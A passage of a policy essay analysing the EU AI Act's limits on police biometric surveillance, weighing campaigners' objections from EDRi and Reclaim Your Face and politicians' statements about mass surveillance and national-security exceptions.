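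Whether Hahn's December claim is true depends partly on what "mass surveillance" means. If it means cameras that identify everyone, everywhere and indefinitely, the Act forbids the police to use them. Under the campaigners' broader definition, a lawful two-hour scan of a station is also mass surveillance, because it covers every passenger. Lagodinsky's statement that indiscriminate mass surveillance is "no more possible" depends on the definition too, and it overlooks the exclusion for national security.

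That exclusion lends some support to the speech by Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independence politician who belonged to no political group and voted against the Act. She reminded members that Spain had used the Pegasus spyware on Catalans, with little reaction from the EU, and asked why anyone should trust governments to use the new exceptions in good faith. Delbos-Corfield, who had sat on the Pegasus inquiry, had made much the same argument about Hungary before the deal.

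The campaigners were cautious at first. EDRi (2023) acknowledged on 9 December that the negotiators had won some protections for fundamental rights, but said that the Act as a whole had fallen short and reserved a fuller judgement until the technical drafts appeared. Reclaim Your Face, the coalition to which EDRi belongs, was blunter. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, it argued that the Act would leave most of the dangerous practices lawful and that EU law would set conditions for using them for the first time. EDRi objects that this legitimises live facial recognition, because a government that wants it only has to show that it has met the conditions and no longer has to explain why a democracy should have it at all.

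The objection is hard to sustain legally. The Act does not itself authorise police to scan anyone, since each country must first pass its own law. Before 2024, countries could already have tried to pass such laws, subject to data protection rules and the courts, and no EU list restricted the purposes or offences.

But EDRi's prediction about politics is more persuasive. Ministries can copy a list of permitted uses, and ministers can then present a new police power as implementing European law, as Italy's government did with its 2026 decree. If Parliament's June 2023 position had survived, an Italian minister who wanted live facial recognition for the police would first have had to get EU law changed.
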